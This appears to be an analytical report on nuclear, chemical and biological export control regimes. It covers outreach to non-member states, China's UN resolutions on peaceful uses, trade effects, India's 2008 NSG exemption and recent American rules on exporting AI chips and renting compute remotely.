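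Smugglers also complicate the comparison by changing routes. If inspections at an assisted port push six shipments to an unassisted neighbour, diversion falls at the first port and rises at the second, so the gap between them widens even though total diversion is unchanged. Evaluators therefore need to measure diversion across the whole region as well as the difference between the assisted and unassisted groups.

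Donors could deal with much of the selection problem by drawing lots. They cannot train twenty governments at once, so they could ask which states want help, then choose at random which ten start now and which ten start in three years. Both groups would then consist of governments that wanted help. A donor might reasonably refuse to make an especially dangerous port wait, but it could help that port immediately and draw lots for the rest.

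The checks would be harder to arrange than the lottery. Supplier states would have to inspect the same kinds of goods in both groups, at the same rate, and share results they usually keep to themselves. Host governments, including the ten still waiting for help, would have to admit the inspectors. Seizure data would be easier to collect but could not replace the checks, because a trained customs officer finds more illicit pumps even when no more are passing through.

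## Whether outreach has reduced resentment

Supplier regimes also hope that outreach to non-members will reduce resentment of their rules. Nobody appears to have surveyed non-member governments before and after a briefing, so the best evidence is what those governments say and how they vote at the United Nations. Since 2021, China has proposed four General Assembly resolutions criticising restrictions on the peaceful use of technology. The Assembly adopted all four, and support grew across the first three votes. These votes suggest that outreach has not worked, though only some of the governments' reasons for voting with China concern the regimes.

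### What the critics object to

Many developing states object that the regimes choose their own members. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), Egypt, Indonesia and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement complain that many regimes developed selectively, outside the UN and without properly involving developing countries. The movement prefers universal, negotiated rules, but until it gets them, it wants the existing arrangements to be transparent and open to every state.

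The demand for transparency comes from the regimes' secrecy. An official in the port state from the earlier example can download the finished control list but cannot find out what members said about pumps or about the port state itself. Maletta and colleagues accept that members need confidentiality to discuss smuggling attempts and enforcement cases. But they think a small group that asks everyone else to follow its guidelines should expect demands for openness.

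Developing states also say the controls hold back their development. They argue that the NPT's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" entitles them to training, research and materials without discrimination. Much of the dispute concerns conditions that suppliers added later, especially the "additional protocol", a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors access to more information and places than ordinary safeguards do. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has treated it as a condition for supplying equipment to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Some suppliers want to require it for all new nuclear supply. In a UN report published in 2022, Egypt rejected any such condition on cooperation, and Saudi Arabia opposed agreements outside the NPT that obstruct developing countries' access to technology.

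Brazil dislikes the additional protocol too, but it belongs to the NSG, where any member can block a decision. The group's guidelines accept a regional system of nuclear accounting as an alternative, apparently to accommodate the joint inspection agency of Brazil and Argentina. Egypt, which is outside the group, had no such leverage. The contrast supports the critics' claim that membership affects what the rules contain.

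The last complaint is about double standards. Pakistan, for example, objects to the NSG's treatment of India. Brazil argues that states without nuclear weapons should not take on new burdens while the nuclear powers do too little to disarm. Russia, also an NSG participant, has accused some governments of using the NPT "as a pretext for restricting States' access to nuclear technology".

China is open to the same charge. Its 2022 resolution called for regimes open to all states, yet China has been the main opponent of India's application to the NSG. It argues that applicants must belong to the NPT, which is a defensible position but still a condition of membership.

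### The suppliers' reply and the refusal figures

Suppliers answer that controls make sensitive trade possible, because a company is more willing to sell sensitive equipment when its government has checked the buyer. Under the NSG's guidelines, suppliers should facilitate access to nuclear material for peaceful uses. Brockmann notes that the Australia Group's participants promise not to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons or terrorism. This promise covers less than it seems to, because equipment such as a corrosion-resistant pump could always contribute to a weapon.

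Maletta and colleagues also defend the regimes by arguing that a worldwide body would presumably decide by consensus too, and would find it even harder to keep up with new technology. They add that much of the criticism is misdirected, because individual governments, not the NSG, refuse licences and ban sales to particular countries. Under the "no undercut" rule, however, a single refusal can discourage several suppliers.

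The suppliers' main evidence is that they refuse few licences. The NSG does not collect or publish figures on approvals and refusals, so its statement that few NPT parties have been refused listed items is hard to check. The European Union does publish figures, which show that in 2022 its member states refused 813 licences for dual-use exports, worth 0.04 per cent of the EU's total goods exports. The EU concludes that its controls "do not hinder legitimate trade".

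That percentage is a poor guide to how often applications are refused, because it compares refusals with all exports, including goods such as cars and cheese that need no dual-use licence. A buyer in the port state would want to know what share of applications for listed pumps succeed, and how its own country's rate compares with others. The EU does not break its refusals down by type of item. In January 2025 it began to publish more detail on what its members export and where, which should help with part of the question.

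Even a proper refusal rate would leave out buyers who never applied or who withdrew. In an invented example, 100 factories in developing countries want listed pumps. Thirty never apply, because the manufacturer declines to quote or a bank will not finance the sale. Another ten withdraw after a licensing official hints at a refusal. The office decides on the other 60 and refuses three. The official refusal rate is 5 per cent, but 43 factories did not get their pumps. Some of the thirty that never applied may have been front companies, in which case the controls worked as intended. The refusal rate would not show how many of the thirty were honest buyers, or how many of the approved factories waited a year.

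Some independent evidence supports the suppliers on nuclear power. Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of why civilian nuclear programmes succeed or fail. These mostly point to domestic politics, economics and shocks such as nuclear accidents, and tend not to emphasise export controls. But the same may not be true of medical isotopes or biotechnology, and France, itself a major supplier, suggested in 2004 that the NSG's rules might need review to avoid "unduly stringent" limits on equipment that is not sensitive.

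### China's resolutions and the votes

China first submitted the draft resolution "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security" to the UN General Assembly in 2021. Each version goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly. The table gives the full Assembly's votes, and its last column shows how many of the UN's 193 members had no recorded vote.

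| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

Votes in favour rose by 27 in three years, and in 2024 they exceeded half of the UN's membership for the first time. Votes against did not fall. Abstentions fell by eight and the number of states not voting fell by 19, so on balance most of the new support came from governments that had not voted three years earlier. This looks more like successful mobilisation by China than a change of mind among the regimes' supporters.

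The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed another high vote in favour, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. Guo gave no count, so it is unclear from this account whether support grew again. He tied the resolution to artificial intelligence, saying the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening, and condemned the use of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

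All the texts defend the right to peaceful uses, but China's demands on the regimes have become milder even as the complaints about restrictions have grown stronger. In the 2021 and 2022 resolutions, the Assembly noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on technology persisted. By 2024 it described them as increasing and mentioned "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". The 2022 text called for the regimes to be open to all states, while the 2024 text requested only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". By then China had also stopped calling for a new universal framework negotiated in the Assembly.

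A government that found the 2022 text too radical might therefore have supported the 2024 one without becoming more hostile to the regimes. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the 2026 text calls on states to balance development and security and to avoid restrictions that break their international obligations, and few governments would openly say they want such restrictions.

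### How adherents and assisted states voted

If outreach reduces resentment, the states with the closest contact should be the least willing to support these resolutions. The table shows the positions of five of the NSG's six adherents, along with Kazakhstan and Laos, which have both received help from the EU. Kazakhstan was the Australia Group's only adherent at the time of the first three votes.

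| State | Ties to the regimes or to donors | Position on the resolutions, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Australia Group adherent, NSG participant, EU partner since 2014 | For all three, and a sponsor in 2021 |
| Jordan | NSG adherent, once had a resident EU expert | For all three |
| United Arab Emirates | NSG adherent, within the scope of the EU's Middle East project | For all three |
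| Namibia | NSG adherent | For all three |
| Pakistan | NSG adherent, has applied for membership | For all three, and a sponsor in 2021 and 2024 |
| India | NSG adherent, Australia Group member, EU partner | Abstained |
| Laos | Had EU help with its first dual-use trade law | A sponsor in 2021 |

The sponsors' names come from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) and from the United Nations record of the 2024 committee vote. Laos sponsored the first resolution two years before it adopted its law, so its position is not evidence of what effect that help had.

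The Emirates voted for the first resolution in December 2021, declared in January 2022 that they would follow the NSG's guidelines, and voted for the second resolution in December 2022. In this one case, adherence evidently did not require a government to change its mind about the politics of export controls, and the Emirates may have seen no contradiction between adhering and voting for the resolutions.

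The adherents can also be compared with other states outside the NSG. Maletta and colleagues name six NSG participants that supported the 2024 resolution: Belarus, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa. If these were the only ones, the remaining 99 votes in favour came from the 145 UN members outside the group. Four of the six adherents voted for the resolution (67 per cent), as did 95 of the other 139 outsiders (68 per cent). Six adherents are far too few for a firm conclusion, but these votes show no sign that adherents were friendlier to the regimes than other outsiders were.

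Full membership did not guarantee loyalty either. Mexico, which belongs to both groups, abstained. Brazil abstained in 2022 and voted in favour in 2024, around the end of its term as NSG chair. Argentina, which chaired the group before Brazil, went from abstaining to voting against. The two governments had the same inside knowledge of the NSG but moved in opposite directions, probably for reasons that had little to do with how the group treats outsiders.

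### What else the votes measure

Several governments and commentators think China's real target is American controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. The United States and some allies adopted these controls as national measures, outside the regimes' consensus procedures. China has also challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization, requesting consultations in December 2022. A state that voted for the resolutions may therefore have been supporting China in a trade dispute without objecting to the Australia Group's list of pumps.

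Other governments had their own grievances. Cuba and Iran used the debates to attack American and European sanctions. Disputes over sharing vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic had already made arguments about the Biological Weapons Convention more bitter. Kristin Huang, covering the 2021 committee vote for the *South China Morning Post*, linked the resolution to AUKUS, the agreement for the United States and Britain to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. China regards AUKUS as a double standard, but the NSG didn't create it.

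China also worked hard for votes. In September 2024, leaders from China and 53 African countries met in Beijing and issued a declaration that committed all of them to support the resolution. If all 53 African governments voted for it, they supplied half of that year's 105 votes. The summit cannot explain the earlier growth from 78 to 94 votes, and African support was not new, since 13 of the 27 sponsors in 2021 were African. But the leaders' public commitment could easily have brought in the 11 votes China gained between 2022 and 2024.

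These motives make the votes a poor measure of resentment, though they do not make the complaint insincere. At the First Committee in 2022, China argued that unreasonable restrictions on developing countries had received too little attention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. The argument worked because developing countries had been making it themselves for decades. By 2024, supplier states were saying more openly that China was behind the campaign, and that its policy of sharing technology between civilian and military industry was the real threat to export controls. That criticism of China may be fair, but it does not address the complaints of countries such as Egypt and Namibia.

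Without outreach, support for the resolutions might have been even greater. Briefings may have persuaded some of the 24 states that abstained in 2024 to do so instead of voting in favour, or encouraged China to soften its demands. The voting record can neither confirm this nor rule it out. Testing it would require knowing how similar states with and without outreach would have voted if China had not lobbied them.

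The timing of the votes leaves open the possibility that outreach reduces resentment. The first three all fell in years when the NSG held no collective outreach events and the Australia Group's regional dialogues had apparently lapsed, so they may show how outsiders vote when the regimes make little collective effort to reach them. The full count for 2026 will be the first since the NSG resumed such events, although a single seminar for African states is unlikely to outweigh a summit of African leaders.

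### The calmer years after 2004

The dispute was quieter before China took it up. Brockmann describes the recent criticism as "renewed", and there are signs that the dispute eased for a time after 2004, when the Security Council required all states to have export controls. At the 2010 NPT review conference, the parties encouraged each other to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines and understandings" when developing their controls. NSG participants and a growing number of other states take this to mean the group's guidelines and lists. The wording does not name the NSG, which probably made it easier for the group's critics to accept.

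Many non-members also copied the lists during these years. Resolution 1540 helped bring this about, and outreach may have too. But copying is weak evidence of goodwill. The Emirates and Pakistan, for example, have export controls and still vote for China's resolutions. In many governments, trade or customs officials choose the control list while diplomats decide the vote. A country can also find a list useful and still object that it had no say in it.

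The dispute never fully subsided, though the two sides kept cooperating. The American argument that Article IV gives no unconditional right to nuclear technology dates from the 2005 review conference. An Arms Control Association overview, last reviewed in 2021, still listed the complaint that the Australia Group is at odds with the Biological Weapons Convention's promise of exchange.

### The 2026 review conference

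The NPT's parties have found it harder to agree since then. Their 2022 review conference ended without an agreed document, and observers reported deep disagreement over how to balance peaceful uses, export controls and stronger safeguards. Export controls were only one of the disputes there.

Governments' positions had changed little as they prepared for the 2026 review conference. In a paper for a 2024 preparatory meeting, the Non-Aligned Movement again called restrictions on peaceful nuclear transfers inconsistent with Article IV and criticised "politically motivated" limits on developing countries. It accepted full-scope safeguards but no further conditions. The Vienna Group of Ten, a caucus that includes several nuclear suppliers, wanted new supply to depend on an additional protocol as well. It also thought suppliers should check whether a buyer has its own export controls, in case the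 goods are resold. China told the preparatory meetings that preventing proliferation and promoting peaceful uses support each other, and that governments were increasingly using export controls as a geopolitical tool.

At the conference, the NSG explained its list changes and promoted its good-practice documents. The explanations and documents help an official in the port state decide whether a shipment of pumps needs a licence, but they do not give that official's government any part in writing the list, which the Non-Aligned Movement has been asking for.

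## What technology partner states received in return

A port state that accepts export controls has to spend money on them and may gain no new technology. Any technology it does gain comes through trade or organised transfer. Trade may grow because companies are more willing to sell, and licensing offices more willing to approve sales, to a country they trust to guard what it buys. In an organised transfer, a government or an international agency supplies equipment, training or permission to buy. There is little evidence that countries outside the regimes have gained trade by accepting controls. The largest organised transfers went to states that struck an explicit bargain with suppliers, and export controls were a small part of what those states gave in return.

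### Trade among regime members

The most favourable trade figures are for regime members. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) examines trade between pairs of countries from 1965 to 2010. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade from factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. Pairs in the same regime traded more than the model would otherwise predict. This "sizable" increase varied by regime and was comparable to the effect of a preferential trade agreement, in which countries lower tariffs for each other.

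That would be a large reward for joining, but it is weak evidence of what the port state would gain by copying a control list or accepting a customs course. The study compares members with non-members, so it counts adherents and assisted states among the non-members, which gained less. Some of the extra trade may be business that members would otherwise have done with outsiders. The figures also cover all exports, including wheat and cars as well as listed pumps.

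Countries that join the same regime tend to have other ties too. A table in Fan and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix* lists when countries joined NATO, each regime, and COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Fifteen of COCOM's 17 members were in NATO, as were 26 of the 39 countries that the table shows in the Australia Group by 2010. Estonia joined the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), NATO and the European Union all in 2004. If its trade with Germany grew afterwards, any of the four could have been the reason. A gravity model can account for alliances and trade agreements, but when they start at the same time as regime membership, there is little data to separate their effects.

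Close trading partners may also be likelier to join the same regime in the first place.

### Trade after a country adopts controls

*Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls* (Jones and Karreth, 2010) examined 14 countries that passed export control laws between 1997 and 2005, including Albania, India, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan and Singapore. Only a few belonged to any supplier regime. The US State Department commissioned the study because officials from EXBS, its assistance programme, kept meeting governments that feared controls would hurt their economies.

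Jones and Karreth measured trade in "advanced technology products", a US Census Bureau category of 219 customs codes that includes lasers and industrial robots. They compared each country's trade with the United States and with the 15 older EU members in the three years before and after its law, allowing for changes in national income, population, industry and foreign investment. They found no statistically significant fall in imports or exports after a new law in any version of the calculation, and imports from the EU countries rose.

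Singapore was the only country whose high-technology exports were lower on average after its law. Jones and Karreth attribute this to factories moving within the region. At a Tokyo seminar in 2007, however, a Singaporean official said that trade had grown after the law. Both could be true, since the official may have meant all trade, but the example shows that a government can easily choose figures that support its case.

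The study is reasonable evidence that controls do not cause trade to collapse, but weaker evidence that they increase it. Each calculation uses fewer than a hundred yearly observations, and trade in these goods varies widely from year to year, so a modest effect in either direction would be hard to detect. Most of the 219 codes also cover goods that need no licence. Jones and Karreth chose this broad category because control lists change too often to compare over time and few countries publish figures for dual-use trade.

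Another problem is that the equations compare each country only with its own past. They include no countries without controls, and no term for years in which high-technology trade grew everywhere. A worldwide boom in electronics could therefore be mistaken for a reward for passing a law. Jones and Karreth warn against building a general theory on so small a sample.

The study attributes the rise in European imports to EU governments granting more licences once the buyer's country has controls, which lets buyers there get goods they had wanted but could not previously obtain. It contains no licensing data to check either the increase in licences or the unmet demand. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the suppliers' usual defence that they refuse very few licences, and a government that hears both arguments is likely to notice. If refusals are as rare as the EU's figures suggest,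 ending them could not add much to a country's imports. A large increase after a country adopts controls would mean that a lot of trade had been blocked before, probably because companies declined orders or buyers never placed them.

In the mid-1980s the United States changed its export law so that countries outside COCOM could receive easier licensing if they had comparable controls. However, research by Matthew Fuhrmann, summarised by Jones and Karreth, suggests that politics matters more than customs procedure. He studied American dual-use exports to 128 countries over ten years and found that a buyer's political system, and whether it was an American ally, did much to explain how much it received.

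People who work on export controls in Southeast Asia tend to believe that the controls bring trade benefits. Early, Jones and colleagues report in *Strategic Trade Controls in Southeast Asia* on a 2020 seminar attended by more than 90 officials, company representatives and researchers. Participants argued that developing countries benefit less through exports than through high-technology imports, access to Western markets and the trust of suppliers. They also saw gains for individual firms, such as logistics companies that can charge for handling declarations.

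The same report acknowledges that earlier studies had data limitations and that some used "less-than-ideal methodologies". It adds that many governments in the region remain sceptical because they prioritise growth and have seen export controls used to coerce. Those who make the optimistic case are seldom neutral. EXBS supported the seminar, and Scott Jones contributed to both the report and the 2010 study. Preble was the methods consultant for a later Pacific Forum project on trade and foreign investment, which was part of an initiative to promote export controls in the region.

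### Trade agreements with the European Union

Any better market access that the EU gave its outreach partners as a reward should appear in its trade agreements. Caponetti, in *Looking for the correlation between EU international trade policy...*, checked the 32 countries that were partners around 2016. Eighteen had signed an agreement with the EU, eight were negotiating one, and six had not begun negotiations.

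Those numbers are less encouraging than they look, because the EU partly chooses its outreach partners for their importance in trade and many of the agreements came before the outreach. Caponetti found that agreements from before Resolution 1540 took no account of the partner's export controls. She argues that the EU now tends to bring a country into its outreach programme before it opens trade talks. She also thinks that outreach serves the EU's trade priorities, and that this could damage the EU's credibility on non-proliferation.

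Seven of the 18 agreements contain a clause on weapons of mass destruction. Georgia's, for example, commits both sides to an effective system of export controls that also covers transit. Such a clause formally makes export controls part of the same bargain as market access. Caponetti compared Kazakhstan, which has the clause, with Jordan, which does not, to see whether it made a practical difference. EU outreach had much the same results in both countries. Each had translated the EU's control list and was working on new rules, though Kazakhstan had also set up a centre for identifying dual-use goods.

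Vietnam's case suggests that a country can get a trade agreement without adopting dual-use export controls. Its free trade agreement with the EU took effect in August 2020, when Vietnam still had no dedicated law on dual-use trade. Counting agreements also cannot show whether any partner bought more listed equipment, since a lower tariff on shoes, for example, does not help a factory that is waiting for a licence for a pump.

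### The IAEA's technical cooperation programme

The main organised channel for civilian nuclear technology is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which serves about 150 countries and territories.

Suppose a hospital in the port state wants to open a radiotherapy ward. The government and the IAEA normally have a framework agreement setting the country's priorities for several years. A national liaison officer submits the hospital's idea, and IAEA staff check that it fits those priorities and that the hospital could run the machine safely. Together they turn the idea into a plan with a budget. A committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors reviews the plan with all the others, and the Board approves the whole programme on a two-year cycle. The IAEA then buys equipment, sends experts and pays for doctors and physicists to train abroad.

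Approval does not guarantee funding. The Board can approve a project for which there is no money, and the project then waits for a donor, much as requests do on the 1540 Committee's list. The programme depends mainly on a Technical Cooperation Fund, to which member states contribute voluntarily against a yearly target. In the mid-2020s that target has been roughly €90 million to €100 million, or more than €600,000 per recipient country. Recipients pay a small share of the cost of their own national projects. EXBS, which is only one donor's programme for guarding technology, could most recently commit $55 million, about half the size of the fund.

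The conditions are modest. A recipient promises not to use the help for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose, accepts safeguards where the project requires them, and follows the agency's safety standards. Projects related to sensitive work, such as uranium enrichment, receive extra scrutiny. Recipients do not have to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so India, Israel and Pakistan have all received help. They also do not need an export control law, so although the programme gives the port state a good reason to join the IAEA, it gives it no reason to inspect pumps.

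The Board can still cut off help for political reasons. In 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, the Board halted or restricted 22 of the 55 projects involving Iran.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) thought in 2009 that the safeguards against misuse were too weak. It reported that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as state sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. American officials tried to review proposed projects for proliferation risks, but for 97 per cent of the 1,565 proposals that the Energy Department examined from 1998 to 2006, the IAEA had provided only a title. The GAO also criticised how the programme measured its results.

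The GAO suggested that Congress consider withholding the share of American contributions that would go to such countries. The State Department objected strongly. IAEA officials said that they judged requests on technical merit and did not sort members into good and bad. This approach carries a risk, since training in nuclear physics can be useful to a weapons programme. It also explains why the IAEA programme attracts less resentment than the supplier regimes do, since recipients do not need the approval of a group they cannot join. The GAO's figures show that the United States could not assess the risk properly, but not that any of the projects helped a weapons programme.

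### US nuclear cooperation agreements

Technical cooperation can equip a cancer ward but does not supply power stations, which countries have to buy. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. A buyer without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. It must also obtain American consent before it resells what it bought, or enriches or reprocesses the material. If it tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of everything it bought. Before an agreement takes effect, Congress has a period in which to block it. Once it is in force, companies still need a licence for each export, and the buyer pays the full price.

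The United Arab Emirates obtained a nuclear power plant through this route. It passed its export control law in 2007, and its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States took effect in December 2009. In the agreement, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, which American law did not require. The same month, it ordered four reactors from South Korea for about $20 billion. The design contained American technology, so the sale depended on the agreement. The fourth reactor entered commercial service in 2024, and the plant now supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity.

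This is a far larger transfer of technology than any assistance programme has provided. The export control law probably helped, since A. Q. Khan's network had moved goods through Dubai a few years earlier, but so did the promise not to enrich and the ability to pay. Jordan worked with the EU on export controls and adhered to the NSG's guidelines, but its long talks with Washington stalled because it would not give up the right to enrich, and it still had no agreement in 2025. The United States evidently gave more weight to a promise about enrichment than to a control list.

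The Philippines, whose licensing office opened after fifteen years of work, got its own agreement with the United States in July 2024. The agreement allows Philippine power companies to seek to buy an American reactor, but they do not have one yet.

### Cooperation under Article X

Biology has no equivalent of the IAEA. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise under Article X to exchange equipment and knowledge, but the convention has only a support unit in Geneva with a handful of staff and no budget for laboratories. In 2011 the members set up a database where governments can post requests for help and offers of it. This matchmaking has the same weakness as the 1540 Committee's, which is that nobody has to answer a request.

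Most of what rich countries report under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention is health aid, such as training in disease surveillance, that they give through other channels. This aid may do a great deal of good, but a developing country can still object that the donors would have given it anyway and chose the recipients themselves. In 2022 the convention's members asked a working group to design a mechanism for cooperation, but the group had not agreed on one by the end of 2025.

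The Australia Group itself offers non-members help with export controls, such as advice on licensing fermenters, but does not provide facilities such as vaccine laboratories. Individual members do pay for laboratories abroad, but they do so as health donors, and recipient countries do not have to adopt the group's control lists to qualify.

Suppliers answer that buyers can get most of the equipment through ordinary trade. Richard Cupitt tested this in a 2001 study that Jones and Karreth describe. He looked at American exports of relevant chemical and biological goods to nine countries associated with negotiating papers that called for an end to the Australia Group: China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Mexico, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. He found no sign that controls significantly constrained their development. Cupitt stressed that the study covered only selected goods from a single supplier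 and did not follow the trade over time.

Two of those nine countries, Mexico and India, were once linked to demands for the Australia Group's abolition but have since joined it and now help write its control lists.

### India's 2008 exemption

India is the clearest case of a state accepting controls in exchange for technology. It had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and after 1992 the NSG's full-scope safeguards rule shut it out of nearly all nuclear trade. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal to end this exclusion. A few weeks earlier, India's parliament had passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction that included controls on exports, transit and brokering.

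| What India gave | What India received |
|---|---|
| Separation of its civilian and military nuclear plants, with IAEA safeguards on 14 of 22 reactors by 2014 | Permission for NSG participants to sell it fuel, reactors and technology for safeguarded civilian plants |
| An additional protocol with the IAEA | An exemption from the rule that every nuclear site must be under safeguards |
| Export controls in line with the lists of the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime, and a promise not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology | A nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, with consent in principle to reprocess American-supplied fuel |
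| A renewed promise not to test, and support for a treaty to end production of material for bombs | Continued freedom to run its weapons programme, with eight reactors outside safeguards |

India's exemption from NSG rules took several steps, each dependent on the one before. India published its separation plan in March 2006, and Congress changed American law that December. The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The NSG then had to agree by consensus, and its first meeting that August failed. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other participants wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another weapon, and wanted to exclude enrichment technology. The group approved the exemption on 6 September, after India's foreign minister restated the promise not to test and the United States lobbied hard. The final text has no automatic cut-off, but it lets participants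 call a meeting if they are worried.

Indian reactors were running at about half their capacity in 2008–09, largely for lack of uranium. France, Russia and Kazakhstan soon began to supply it, and by 2012–13 the reactors were running at about 80 per cent, although new Indian mines account for some of the recovery. In 2015 Canada, whose reactor had helped India carry out its first nuclear test, agreed to sell India about 3,000 tonnes of uranium over five years.

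Russia started work on more reactors at Kudankulam, in the far south of India, where it was already building two under an older contract. The United States had done most of the diplomacy for India's exemption from export controls, but by the end of 2025 no American company had built a reactor there. Much of the delay came from a 2010 Indian law that could make suppliers pay for an accident, which India's parliament did not replace until December 2025.

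India also gained outside the nuclear field. In 2011 the United States removed several Indian space and defence organisations from its list of restricted buyers, and in 2018 it gave India the kind of easier licensing that it gives close allies. These gains are consistent with the idea that export controls build the trust that leads to trade. But the United States also wanted India as a partner against China, so it is hard to say how much of this access resulted from India's export controls.

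Pakistan's main objection was that foreign fuel for India's civilian reactors could free domestic uranium for weapons. Suppose India's mines produce 100 tonnes a year and its civilian reactors need 80, which leaves 20 for the military. If India then imports 60 tonnes for the civilian reactors, they need only 20 from the mines, which leaves 80 for the military. India could do this without putting imported uranium into a bomb or deceiving inspectors. Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who supported the deal, replied in 2006 that India already had enough uranium for a much larger arsenal than it seemed to want. If he was right, the extra uranium made little difference to the number of weapons. But the safeguards could not guarantee this, because they did not cover the eight military reactors.

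Pakistan also asked for criteria that any state outside the NPT could meet. The suppliers had a reason to treat the two countries differently, since Khan had sold Pakistani technology to Libya and others, while India had mostly not exported its own. But they did not write that reason into a general rule, so Pakistan had no list of steps that would earn it the same treatment. It turned to China, which agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma and justified the sale by citing an agreement made before China joined the NSG. From 2009 Pakistan blocked negotiations on the treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons, which India had promised to support as part of its deal.

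The other complaint came from states that had given up nuclear weapons. They had accepted safeguards on everything they owned to get nuclear trade, and India could now get it with safeguards on only some of its plants. Defenders of the exemption said that India was never going to disarm, and that having 14 reactors under inspection was better than having a handful. That is a fair argument about India, but it is less persuasive to a government like Egypt's, which suppliers were asking to accept an additional protocol on top of the full safeguards it already had.

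India found that suppliers could later change the terms. In 2011 the NSG made NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which excluded India from that trade less than three years after the exemption. Indian officials protested that this took back part of the bargain. The United States replied that the exemption still stood. India had no vote in the group and could not block the change.

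## What AI suppliers now offer other states

AI has no supplier regime. The United States, China and a few other governments each decide what AI technology to export, and a state that wants it must deal with each separately. Some of their offers resemble India's nuclear exemption, in which suppliers gave access in return for controls. But these governments have no common control list for AI, and none of them has to consult the others before making an exception.

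AI chips are the most tightly controlled input. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the advanced ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so its licensing decisions matter most. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate computing services, which let customers use chips in someone else's data centre. Models are the least controlled input. Developers usually keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access, but some publish a model's weights (the numbers set during training), so that anyone can download and run it.

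### The American rule of November 2026

The United States last rewrote its AI chip rules on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in these countries if the exporter reports the sale.

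The rule also covers remote use. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre instead of smuggling them, which leaves customs officers with nothing to inspect. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

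*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Suppose a company in the port state from the earlier example rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer. The total is 7.9 million units, so the company needs no licence under this part of the rule. If it rents the same developer another 500 at a second, linked data centre, the total rises to 15.8 million and the company needs a licence.

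Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about whether these earlier arrangements were legal "contestable". The bureau is taking comments until January, so details may change.

The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower standing in the American export control system. This goes further than the 2007 draft rule that preceded new export control laws in the Emirates and Malaysia.

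### Country tiers that never applied

The November rule formally withdrew the AI diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had published in January 2025. The diffusion rule tried to set terms for chip sales worldwide by sorting countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips with few limits, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Most countries fell in between and were each capped at about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, not counting small orders.

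A government in the middle tier could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. A data centre company could obtain a larger allowance by meeting American standards for guarding its chips and checking its customers. Outsiders could therefore see in advance what would earn them more access. Pakistan had asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for similar criteria without success. Poland belongs to all four of the older regimes but was still left out of the top tier and capped.

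After protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The formal withdrawal took another eighteen months, and the promised replacement was unclear for much of that time. The table compares how the two sets of rules treat selected destinations.

| Destination | Diffusion rule of January 2025, never enforced | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
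|---|---|---|
| Japan | Few limits | No licence needed for the destination |
| India | Capped | No licence needed for the destination |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Capped | Licence needed, unless the buyer is an American company |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Capped | Licence needed, as before 2025 |
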